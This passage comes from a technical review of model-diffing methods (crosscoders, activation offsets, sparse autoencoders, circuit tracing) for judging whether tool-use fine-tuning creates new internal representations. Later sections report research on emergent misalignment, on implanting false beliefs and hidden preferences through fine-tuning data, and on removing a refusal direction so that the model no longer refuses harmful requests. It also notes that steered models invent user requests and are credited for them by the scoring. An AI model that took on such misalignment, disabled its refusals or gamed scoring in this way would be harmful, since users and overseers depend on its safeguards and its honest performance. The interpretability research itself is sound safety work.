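h_f ≈ Σ f_j v_j + c_f

A feature therefore has one activation at each token but two directions, u_j in the starting model and v_j in the fine-tuned one. If it helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's states, u_j should shrink during training. The usual measure compares the lengths of the two vectors:

ρ_j = ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖))

This gives 0.5 if u_j and v_j have equal lengths, 1 if u_j is zero, and 0 if v_j is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to the fine-tuned model if its value is at least 0.9.

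The ratio doesn't measure direction, so a feature that training rotated by 60° without changing its length still counts as shared. It also can't detect rewiring in later layers, because the crosscoder only describes the states at its own layer.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, that reserves some features for each model in advance and leaves the rest shared. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, regardless of the data. In a comparison of a Qwen and a Llama model, one of the features reserved for Qwen controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives.

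### Why old features can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which a standard crosscoder can mistake a shared feature for a new one. Both come from the penalty that keeps most features inactive:

λ Σ f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

Complete shrinkage is one of these errors. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the starting model, along the same direction. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the contributions become 0.8 and 0, so ρ = 1. The feature looks entirely new, although training only made it five times stronger. For tool calls, this would be a serious mistake because it would make reweighting look like a new representation.

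The other error, latent decoupling, splits one feature into two. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each, which also totals 2λ, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with each feature appearing specific to a different model even though their directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

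To detect these errors, they measure how well a suspect feature explains the other model's states. They find the β_s that minimises Σ ‖β_s f_j v_j − h_s‖², find β_f in the same way for the fine-tuned model, and divide β_s by β_f. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it is 0.2, which exposes the error.

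They also recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. This removes the pressure to shorten u_j. It also discourages duplicates, because a pair takes up two of the kept activations instead of one.

In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. Most of the chat-specific features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues then put the base model's hidden states into the chat model's later layers, added some of the features, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest ratios, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the answer, and adding the lower half closed 6%.

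The repaired method isn't enough to answer our question. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an old one that now activates on different text. The encoder computes f_j from both models together, so f_j doesn't show when either model alone would have activated the feature.

They also found that 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. When they used the chat model's states at the template tokens and the base model's states elsewhere, the predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the features. So a comparison with a base model tends to find features for the chat format.

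### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder can also fail to find a real change. It can use only a limited number of features at once, and narrow fine-tuning affects few tokens, so features that both models use all the time tend to take the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two states:

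‖(h_f − h_s) − Σ f_j (v_j − u_j)‖²

The method designates a fifth of the features as shared and leaves them out of the sum, so they can't account for the difference. The training text includes answers written by one model or the other, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

They tested ten models trained on narrow behaviours, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving bad medical advice. Their method found a feature that affected the behaviour in all ten, compared with six for an earlier design that also designates shared features. As a check, they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The length ratios, calculated with a slightly different formula that also gives 0.5 for equal lengths, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term doesn't seem to create false differences.

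### How ToolRL trains a model

The trained model in Shportko and colleagues' comparison comes from Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*. Their prompt lists the available tools and asks for a passage of reasoning followed by a tool call, a written answer or both, with separate markers around each part. A program then scores the output. It gives 1 point if the required parts appear in the right order, and between −3 and 3 points for the content of the call:

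correctness = 6 × (marks earned / marks possible) − 3

A call with two arguments is marked out of four, with one mark for the tool's name, one for the argument names and one for each argument's value. If one value is wrong, the correctness score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. With the point for format, the total reward is 2.5.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

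A = (r − μ) / σ

The update makes answers with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. If all four get the same reward, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO therefore depends on the starting model already writing a better call some of the time.

Qian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 33.0% on the function-calling benchmark BFCL and 51.6% on another benchmark, API-Bank. GRPO on 4,000 examples raised these scores to 53.0% and 67.0%. This is the kind of training that interests us, because the model could already use tools some of the time and became more reliable.

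BFCL also has prompts where a listed tool fits the request and prompts where none does. The results make it possible to see whether training only made the model more inclined to call:

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Calls when a tool fits | Declines when none fits | BFCL overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 65% | 56% | 33% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 400 examples | 94% | 8% | 34% |
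| Supervised fine-tuning, 4,000 examples | 78% | 75% | 42% |
| GRPO, 4,000 examples | 88% | 85% | 53% |

After supervised fine-tuning on 400 examples, the model calls a tool almost regardless of whether one fits the request. A lower threshold for calling would have this effect. After GRPO, the model makes more appropriate calls and fewer inappropriate ones, which a lower threshold can't explain. Its calls must now depend more on whether a tool fits. Training may have strengthened an old signal of fit, strengthened the model's response to that signal, or created a new signal.

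The percentages in the first column are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/18, so they seem to come from very few prompts. The paper also prints two nearly identical rows for the 7B model after training on 400 examples, so one of them may be a copying error. And a model can score well on declining because it can't write a valid call. This is probably true of the untrained 1.5B model, which declines on 82% of prompts where no tool fits but gets only 16% of the calls right in one of BFCL's main categories.

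### Forty-eight crosscoders

Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders on 40,000 samples of web text and 40,000 ToolRL examples. They varied the number of features (8,192 or 16,384), how many could be active at once (45, 90 or 160) and the penalties. Twelve crosscoders had no reserved features, and the other 36 had 3%, 5% or 10% of their features reserved for each model.

They then replaced a model's hidden states with the crosscoder's reconstruction, let the model continue, and scored its output on 100 new ToolRL prompts. "Format accuracy" requires the output to contain a field for the tool's name and the marker that opens a call. "Tool correctness" requires a name that approximately matches a tool listed in the prompt. It doesn't test whether the tool suits the request or the arguments are right.

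Reconstruction raised the trained model's tool correctness from 19% to 50.1% on average, with gains between 7 and 64 points across the crosscoders. The gain is surprising because reconstruction loses information and normally makes a model worse. Shportko and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of active features removes noise that interferes with tool calls.

But the original 19% is also surprising, because reinforcement learning had rewarded this model for writing calls in this format. Qian and colleagues report that their trained 3B model gets about 80% right in two of BFCL's categories. The score may be low because Shportko and colleagues stopped each answer after 200 tokens, and the model has to write its reasoning before the call.

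An example in their paper suggests another possibility. They describe the prompt as a list of seven tools with formatting instructions, and don't mention a user request. The trained model replies that the request is unclear and asks what the user wants. This counts as a failure, but it was the right answer if the prompt really contained no request. If many of the 100 prompts were like this, a rise in tool correctness could just mean that the model asks fewer sensible questions.

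For the base model, reconstruction raised tool correctness from 0% to 6.8%, while format accuracy stayed at 0% with every crosscoder. The base model began to name tools in ordinary prose but never wrote a call. Shportko and colleagues call this "capability spillover" and interpret it to mean that shared features carry part of the choice of tool, while the format of the call remains in features specific to the trained model.

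Simpler explanations could account for the 6.8%. Half of the crosscoder's training data came from ToolRL, so its reconstructions may push any hidden state towards what is typical of text about tools. The encoder also normally reads both models' states. If it received both during this test, it could have passed information from the trained model to the base model. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same text, but only on the base model, would be a good control. If it raised tool correctness just as much, the trained model would not be the source of the gain.

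### One feature and 65 points

To choose features for steering, Shportko and colleagues ranked them by how much more active they were on ToolRL text than on web text. They then amplified a feature's existing contribution to the trained model's hidden state:

h_f ← h_f + (α − 1) f_j v_j

With α = 32, this adds 31 times what the feature already contributes. The best result came from a single reserved feature at layer 13 of 36, which raised tool correctness by 65 points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 82. A single feature also raised correctness by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested, and the other two had no suitable reserved feature.

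The feature by itself probably adds less than 65 points. Reconstruction alone, with the same crosscoder, brought the trained model to 57% on the larger set of 100 prompts. A 65-point gain on the 40 prompts requires a baseline of 35% or lower, so it can't have started from 57%. If the baseline was the unmodified model, at about 19%, and the steered run included the reconstruction, reconstruction could account for 38 of the 65 points. The researchers also picked the best result from many combinations of features and strengths and did not repeat it on new prompts.

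Some of the gain comes from tool calls that answer requests the model invented. In the example with seven tools, the model with the feature amplified writes a request on the user's behalf, asking how to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, and then calls the tool that splits lists. The scoring counts this as correct. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw the same kind of invention when they steered Qwen3-4B.

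To find out what the reserved features respond to, Shportko and colleagues had a language model describe the texts that activated each one most. It described the feature that gave 65 points in terms of dialogue structure, where a response follows a tool call. They conclude that the top reserved features detect the template, including its markers and standard wording, rather than represent a general idea of tool use.

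The descriptions are not very reliable. The paper lists ten features from another of the crosscoders and tests whether a language model can use each description to recognise text that activates the feature. Accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 90%, and only four descriptions met the researchers' standard of 80%. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, earlier preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things.

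The selection method also ranks template detectors highly, even if they have nothing to do with the decision to call a tool. This is because ToolRL prompts contain the call markers and instructions for using them, while web pages almost never do. Gong and colleagues' verb pairs avoid this problem, since both prompts in a pair contain the same template. A template feature could still plausibly promote calls, since the format template alone strongly pushed Qwen3-8B towards making one.

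### Is the reserved feature new?

Shportko and colleagues plotted the decoder directions of a crosscoder with 8,192 features, including 819 reserved for each model. The reserved features formed clearly separate groups. Among those reserved for the trained model, 98% of nearest neighbours belonged to the same group. From a crosscoder of the same size with no reserved features, they then selected the 819 features whose vectors were longest in the trained model relative to the base model. Of these features' nearest neighbours, 16% were also in the selected group, not far above the 10% expected by chance.

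The researchers conclude that the crosscoder's design causes the separation. The separation therefore can't be evidence that reinforcement learning created a separate set of features. This design would reserve 819 features for each model even if the two models were identical. Training a crosscoder on two identical models, as Kassem and colleagues did with their own method, would show how separate and how effective the reserved features look when the models don't differ.

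The steering results for other features also weaken the case for novelty. The table gives the best gain in tool correctness, in percentage points, for different numbers of amplified features:

| Number amplified | Reserved for trained model | Shared | Crosscoder without reserved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| Most tested | 47.5 (7 features) | 62.5 (38 features) | 70.0 (33 features) |

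Steering with 38 shared features, which the crosscoder uses to describe both models, works almost as well as steering with the one reserved feature. Each figure is uncertain by at least 15 points in either direction, so the differences between the highest figures mean little. One feature is easier to inspect and control than 38, but the reserved features are not the only way to produce a tool call.

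All of these experiments steered the trained model. Features reserved for the base model necessarily had no effect, because the design gives them no direction in the trained model. Shportko and colleagues steer with these features only to check their code.

Testing whether a feature is new in the sense used here requires adding its direction to the starting model. Kassem and colleagues did this for other behaviours. One of their models had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Its starting model normally rejects this claim, but accepted it when they added the feature's direction. Directions from models trained on harmful advice also made their starting models give harmful answers. The later layers could therefore already respond to these directions before fine-tuning, and training made the directions active. Another model had acquired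 a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Adding its direction to the starting model only produced more talk about animals in general, so a direction's effect can also carry over partially. Nobody has shown what the reserved tool feature does in a model without ToolRL training.

The base model's score of 0% also doesn't establish that it lacked the ability. Shportko and colleagues used one fixed prompt and did not look for one that would bring out the base model's tool use. They don't claim that reinforcement learning installed an ability the base model wholly lacked. Oh and colleagues' light harness, described earlier, shows how much such a score can depend on the prompt and on the program that reads the calls.

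### Two stages of training in one comparison

The most serious problem is the choice of models. Shportko and colleagues compare the trained model with Qwen2.5-3B, but Qian and colleagues report starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The name of the released checkpoint omits "Instruct", which may explain the choice. If the checkpoint comes from the published runs, the comparison includes two stages of training, instruction tuning followed by ToolRL, so a feature missing from the base model could have come from either stage.

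The instruction-tuned model already called tools on many benchmark prompts. Instruction tuning is also a plausible source of the reserved features, since Minder and colleagues found many features for template tokens by comparing only a base model and its chat version. A crosscoder trained on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct might find similar template detectors without any reinforcement learning for tools.

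We need to compare Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the ToolRL model. As a quick first step, we could apply Minder and colleagues' check to the existing feature, measuring how well its activations and direction explain the instruction-tuned model's states on the same text. A ratio near 1 would mean the feature existed before ToolRL. The check needs no new training, and the three models should share coordinates because they have a common origin.

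A new crosscoder for this pair would have to be sensitive to small changes. Some of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos measured had barely changed, and ToolRL may have changed its starting model just as little. Kassem and colleagues' method seems better suited to small changes than the one used by Shportko and colleagues, who name Kassem's method as a promising next step.

It would also help to include a supervised model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses two-model crosscoders to compare a supervised model and a reinforcement-learning model with their common base model. Qian and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 4,000 examples. A feature that appears in both would probably reflect the examples and their format, while one that appears only after GRPO could help explain why that model became better at both calling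 tools and declining to call them.

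## Supervised fine-tuning and the shift it leaves in every hidden state

Supervised fine-tuning on tool calls may move all of a model's hidden states in a similar direction, whether or not the prompt involves tools. A linear probe could then tell almost perfectly whether a hidden state came from the model before or after fine-tuning, even if the model had gained no new internal state for tool calls.

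### How a small offset misleads a probe

We can write the fine-tuned model's hidden state on a prompt x as

h_f(x) = h_s(x) + m + r(x)

where h_s(x) is the starting model's state on the same prompt, m is the average change over all prompts, and r(x) is the part of the change that depends on the prompt. We call m the offset.

Suppose each hidden state has 4,096 numbers that vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and training adds 0.1 to each of them and changes nothing else. Each number shifts by only a tenth of its standard deviation, but the whole offset has length 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. Along m, the direction of the offset, the two models' mean states are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so with a cut-off halfway between them we can tell which model produced a state 99.9% of the time.

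The offset m can also contaminate a comparison that seems to be about tool calls. A researcher might average the fine-tuned model's states on prompts where it calls a tool, then subtract the starting model's average on prompts where it answers in text. The result is the tool-call vector plus m. If the tool-call vector has length 2 in both models and is perpendicular to m, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with m and only 0.30 with the tool-call vector.

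An offset can still affect behaviour. In the reweighting example from the first section, the average projection on d rose from 2 to 4 on prompts that need a tool. An offset of 2 along d would produce the same rise, but it would also raise the projection on all other prompts. If their projections started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the share of these prompts that led to a call would rise from 0.1% to 16%. This may be another reason why Qian and colleagues' model called tools almost indiscriminately after supervised fine-tuning on 400 examples.

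### Tool training changes states on general prompts

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *CITI*, looked for a common shift after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on tool use. For each kind of task t, they computed the incremental change

ICC_t = (1/N) Σ (h_f − h_s)

over 1,000 inputs. Each input consisted of an instruction and a randomly cut-off part of the correct answer, and they took the hidden state at its last token. They then computed the cosine between the change on tool tasks and the change on mathematics, coding, factual questions and general conversation.

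Fine-tuning changed the hidden states in related directions on tool tasks and general tasks, more so than in a comparison with a copy of the model trained to write code. Hao and colleagues plot the cosine similarities between these changes layer by layer and call the pattern a co-directional shift. They hypothesize that the fine-tuned model can no longer properly separate tool-related inputs from unrelated ones, so different instructions produce more similar hidden states and general performance suffers.

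The cosine can't establish this. After training, the average difference between tool and general inputs is

new difference = old difference + (ICC_tool − ICC_general)

If both changes equal m, their cosine is 1 and the two kinds of input are as far apart as before. If the changes point in the same direction but one is twice as long, the cosine is still 1, but the two kinds of input may have moved closer together or further apart. A direct test would be to train a probe to separate tool-related from unrelated inputs in each model and compare the results.

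Fine-tuning did reduce general performance. Full fine-tuning on the API-Bank benchmark raised the share of correct calls from 33% to 56% but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79% to 26%. With a low-rank adapter, the model got 66% of calls right and scored 77% on GSM8K.

To prevent the damage, Hao and colleagues added a router that sends tool-related inputs through extra adapters and leaves other inputs mostly to the original network. This greatly reduced the co-directional shift. But a simpler version, which had no router and trained only the least important tenth of the network's components, scored 80% on GSM8K, against 77% for the full method, and matched the full method on code. Keeping general ability therefore doesn't seem to require separating the two kinds of input.

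The choice of token is also a problem for our question. Partway through a correct answer, the model may already be writing a tool call, so the change in hidden states on tool inputs mixes the decision to call the tool with filling in its arguments.

### Training topics that show up in unrelated text

An offset can also carry information about the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. To measure each model's offset, they ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states across the texts, halfway through the layers.

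To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word and recorded which words became probable. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments", although the text used to compute the difference had nothing to do with finance. At the most informative token position, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. An AI agent given these words, along with text generated while the difference was added to the model's hidden states, identified the general aim of the training in 91% of models with at most five questions to the model. An agent without this information did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

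To test whether the offset also affects predictions, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along the average difference with the starting model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them. The researchers interpret the offset as a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors by always representing that subject.

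If this is right, more varied data should weaken the offset, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the traces much fainter. With two unrelated documents for every training document, text steered with the difference resembled the training data about as little as unsteered text did. Some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace.

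Tool-use training sets can be narrow in this sense, because many list tools in every prompt and include a call in every answer. We should expect such training to leave traces of functions and arguments in the model's hidden states even when it reads web pages. Finding these traces would then not be evidence that the model is about to call a tool.

Low-rank adapters make an offset of this kind easy to produce. If an adapter has rank 1, it adds

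ΔW z = b (a·z)

to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input and a and b are vectors learned in training. As *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out in a study of image models, this amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that adapters add to 20 tokens of training text and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairwise cosines were close to 1 or −1, so each adapter added nearly the same direction, up to sign, on both texts. An adapter could still have added more of this direction on some inputs than on others. For tool calls, that variation would belong to r(x) and could affect when the model calls a tool.

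The shift is sometimes less uniform than this. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how far the hidden states for a set of entities moved during supervised fine-tuning, and how much their relative positions changed. Both measures rose. If the states had only moved as a block, their relative positions would have stayed the same.

### When separate training runs find the same direction

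Different fine-tuning runs can also produce similar shifts. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress the behaviour across models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether such models also rely on the same attention heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they computed a direction by subtracting the average state on aligned answers from the average state on misaligned answers. They then ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the starting model's state towards this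 direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with the starting model's outputs lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial copy and from 42% to 11% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave average rates of 34%, 55% and 43%. These tests used only nine prompts. All the example answers came from the medical copy, which may make the three directions look more alike than they are.

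*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied three similar fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, their shifts still scored 0.90 on a measure of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters, so a common offset doesn't explain the agreement.

Even so, we can't tell from this agreement whether the direction existed before fine-tuning. All the copies started with the same weights, and training changes the earlier layers so that the later layers produce the desired answers. Because the copies began with identical later layers, different training sets may push hidden states in the same direction even if the starting model never used it. Convergence shows that training from these weights tends towards a particular direction, which the model might already have used or which might simply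 be easy to learn.

The better evidence in Nadaf's study comes from the starting model, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. He gave it the same answer to read under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in hidden state to define a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the starting model's hidden states raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The model's later layers could therefore already respond to these directions. He didn't repeat the test on the base model, so it's unclear whether the directions came from pre-training or instruction tuning.

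Nadaf also removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 28% to 0%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on. The intervention may have kept the model from learning the training data at all, so this result is weaker evidence about how the behaviour spreads to other subjects.

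### Old features in new combinations

We can describe both models' states with a list of features learned from one of them, instead of looking for a single direction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the models' instruction-tuned versions. They measured reconstruction error as the share of variance left unexplained. This error rose by about 5% when the text changed from pre-training data to chats, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

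They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. To check that the autoencoders weren't succeeding only because the two models' states were nearly identical, they selected tokens where the cosine between the states was below 0.9. These were 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For them, they computed

explained ratio = ‖h_f − ĥ_f‖² / ‖h_f − h_s‖²

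where ĥ_f is the reconstruction of the chat model's state, and each term is an average over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's state than the base model's state was. The features active in both models made up only 10–50% of those active in either.

Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the same features describe both models but are active in different places. But a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 leaves a large error relative to the change between the models, and a new direction could be part of that error. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even with a quarter of the training text. Some of that advantage may come from training on chats, and an autoencoder trained on the base model's states for the same chats would show how much.

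They then tested refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They chose the 64 base-model features whose activity in the chat model increased most from harmless to harmful requests, and fitted a combination of those features' vectors to the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the fitted and original directions was only 0.51, but removing either one from the chat model reduced safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding the fitted direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

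A comparison set of 64 features, chosen by their activity in the base model instead, shared only five features with the first set. The direction built from this second set had a cosine of 0.34 and worked poorly. Removing it still left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it produced under 5% refusals.

This makes the refusal result hard to classify. Every feature in the first set existed in the base model, but most were not among the features that responded most to harmful requests there. An old feature that had no connection with refusal before fine-tuning counts as a new representation of refusal in our sense. Adding the fitted direction to the base model would help decide this, but Galichin and colleagues intervened only in the chat model. They did not study tool calls.

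### Why similar states can have different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems at first to report a conflicting result. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. He then compared the model's hidden states before and after training, as well as their features in a fixed sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model. The table gives the average cosine similarities at one early and one late layer, out of 26.

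| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | States, layer 7 | States, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Logical relations between sentences | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |

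The states barely changed direction, while the features changed much more, especially at layer 22. Both can be true because hidden states share a large component, which an autoencoder can put into its constant term instead of its features. Suppose this component has length 10 in both models. On one prompt, the starting model adds feature A with strength 2, and the fine-tuned model adds feature B with strength 2. If the shared component, A and B are all perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two states is 100/104, or 0.96, but the cosine between their feature lists is 0.

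Galichin and colleagues' result is also consistent with this explanation. An autoencoder can reconstruct both states in the example accurately because its list of features includes both A and B. Reconstruction only requires that the list contain suitable features, so it can be accurate even when the two states activate different features, which lowers the cosine between their feature lists. The starting models also differ, since Galichin and colleagues compared base models with chat models, while Chopra fine-tuned a chat model further.

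A low cosine between features doesn't prove that training rewrote anything important. A feature becomes active when its input crosses a threshold, so small changes near the threshold can switch it on or off. Two hidden states of equal length with a cosine of 0.976 still differ by 22% of their length. A constant offset could also cause some of the switching. To tell whether fine-tuning changed the features unusually, we would need to compare its effect on them with that of a random change of the same size.

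Chopra also looked for the main directions of change after subtracting the average change. In the tool-trained model, one direction accounted for 75% of the remaining variance at layer 7, but only 18% at layer 22. This suggests the remaining change is simpler in early layers. However, the tool-calling results are preliminary because they come from 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

He also reports 50 altered features at layer 22 after tool training and 10 at layer 7. Five directions at layer 22 and one at layer 7 altered unusually many features, and the totals match ten features for each of these directions. The totals therefore don't show that training altered five times as many features in late layers.

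### What an old dictionary can miss

An autoencoder trained on the starting model can't add a feature for a direction that became meaningful only after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a direction for tool calls, the part that the old features can't express becomes reconstruction error. The autoencoder assigns the rest to old features that point partly the same way, so a new representation may look like a combination of old ones.

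With a large dictionary, some combination of features usually fits a given vector moderately well. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 features in a 2,304-dimensional space. If the features and e all point in random directions, the 64 features that best match e can be combined into a vector whose cosine with e is about 0.5. Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features for their activity on harmful requests. By the same calculation, 64 features chosen without regard to fit would reach only about 0.12. Their interventions also give better evidence than the cosine of 0.51 alone.

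A researcher looking for a new direction should therefore examine the reconstruction error as well as the features. If a probe on the error predicts tool calls much better in the fine-tuned model than a separate probe does in the starting model, the old dictionary may be missing something relevant. An autoencoder or crosscoder trained with the fine-tuned model's states might find it, subject to the errors described in the previous section.

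### Comparing differences within each model

The tool-call vectors d_s and d_f defined earlier are free of the offset, because each is a difference between call and text prompts within one model. The offset m appears in both of the fine-tuned model's averages and cancels, so on the same prompts

d_f = d_s + (average r on call prompts − average r on text prompts)

If training added only a constant offset, d_s and d_f are identical, even when a probe can tell the models apart perfectly. If d_f has the same direction as d_s but is longer, training strengthened the existing difference. If d_f has a large component in a different direction, that component could be a new representation or an old one that moved during training.

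The comparison still needs the matched prompts described earlier, limited to those on which both models act alike.

Tsatsos and Du et al. calculated their directions within each model, so a constant offset can't explain the angles they found. It might explain why Tsatsos's harm probes still ranked prompts well after distillation but flagged more harmless requests at the default cut-off. An offset along the probe's weight vector would raise every score equally, leaving the AUROC unchanged and pushing more harmless requests over the cut-off.

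The same subtraction works for individual features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures a feature's drift as its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first, and also records how often the feature is active. A researcher can calculate drift separately on call and text prompts. If a feature drifts equally on both, it may reflect the format or subject of the training data. A feature that drifts more on call prompts is a better candidate for representing the decision to call.

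Subtracting the offset doesn't rule it out as a cause of tool calls. To test whether it is one, we can add the offset m to the starting model's hidden states and count tool calls on prompts that do and don't need a tool. If calls rise on both, the offset may explain why a fine-tuned model calls tools more often. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation when training also makes the model more selective about calling them, as supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 examples did for Qian and colleagues' model.

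## Entity tracking and other tasks traced through their circuits

A direction describes what a hidden state contains, but not which parts of the network wrote it or how later parts use it. Researchers find this out by tracing a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out a task. These components, called nodes, are usually attention heads. Each attention block has several heads, and each head copies information from some tokens to others. An edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output affects the later one. Because all components write to the same residual stream, almost any earlier node can affect almost any later one, so tracing a circuit means finding the few edges that matter for the task. If fine-tuning reuses an old ability, we should find the same heads doing the same jobs before and after training.

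### Which object is in which box

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). It compares LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with chatbots. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic, Goat-7B with a low-rank adapter and FLoat-7B without one.

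Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. LLaMA-7B reached 66% and the two arithmetic models 82%, although their training did not involve boxes.

To find the circuit in LLaMA-7B, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a noisy version with other objects and labels, then replaced the signal between two components with its value from the noisy run. If p is the probability of the correct object, the score of that path is

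(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

A path that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 scores −0.25. Starting from the heads that directly affect the output, the researchers worked backwards, adding the heads with the most negative scores at each step. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 remained, counting a head once for each token position where it matters. They divide these into four groups:

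- Five "structure readers" act at the first mention of the box's label and attend to the words around it.
- Twenty "position detectors" act at the label in the question and pick up the object's place in the list.
- Seven "position transmitters" bring this information to the last token.
- Forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the right object and copy its name.

Activation patching provides evidence that the middle two groups carry a position. Suppose the answer to a second prompt is the third object in its list. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from the second prompt into the first, the model tended to name the third object in the first prompt's list. The groups had the same functions in all four models, though the role of the structure readers remained unclear.

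### How much of the improvement the old circuit explains

Prakash and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B's circuit in the fine-tuned models. They kept the circuit's 72 heads and all feed-forward blocks, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. They also traced a new 175-head circuit in Goat-7B and tested it the same way.

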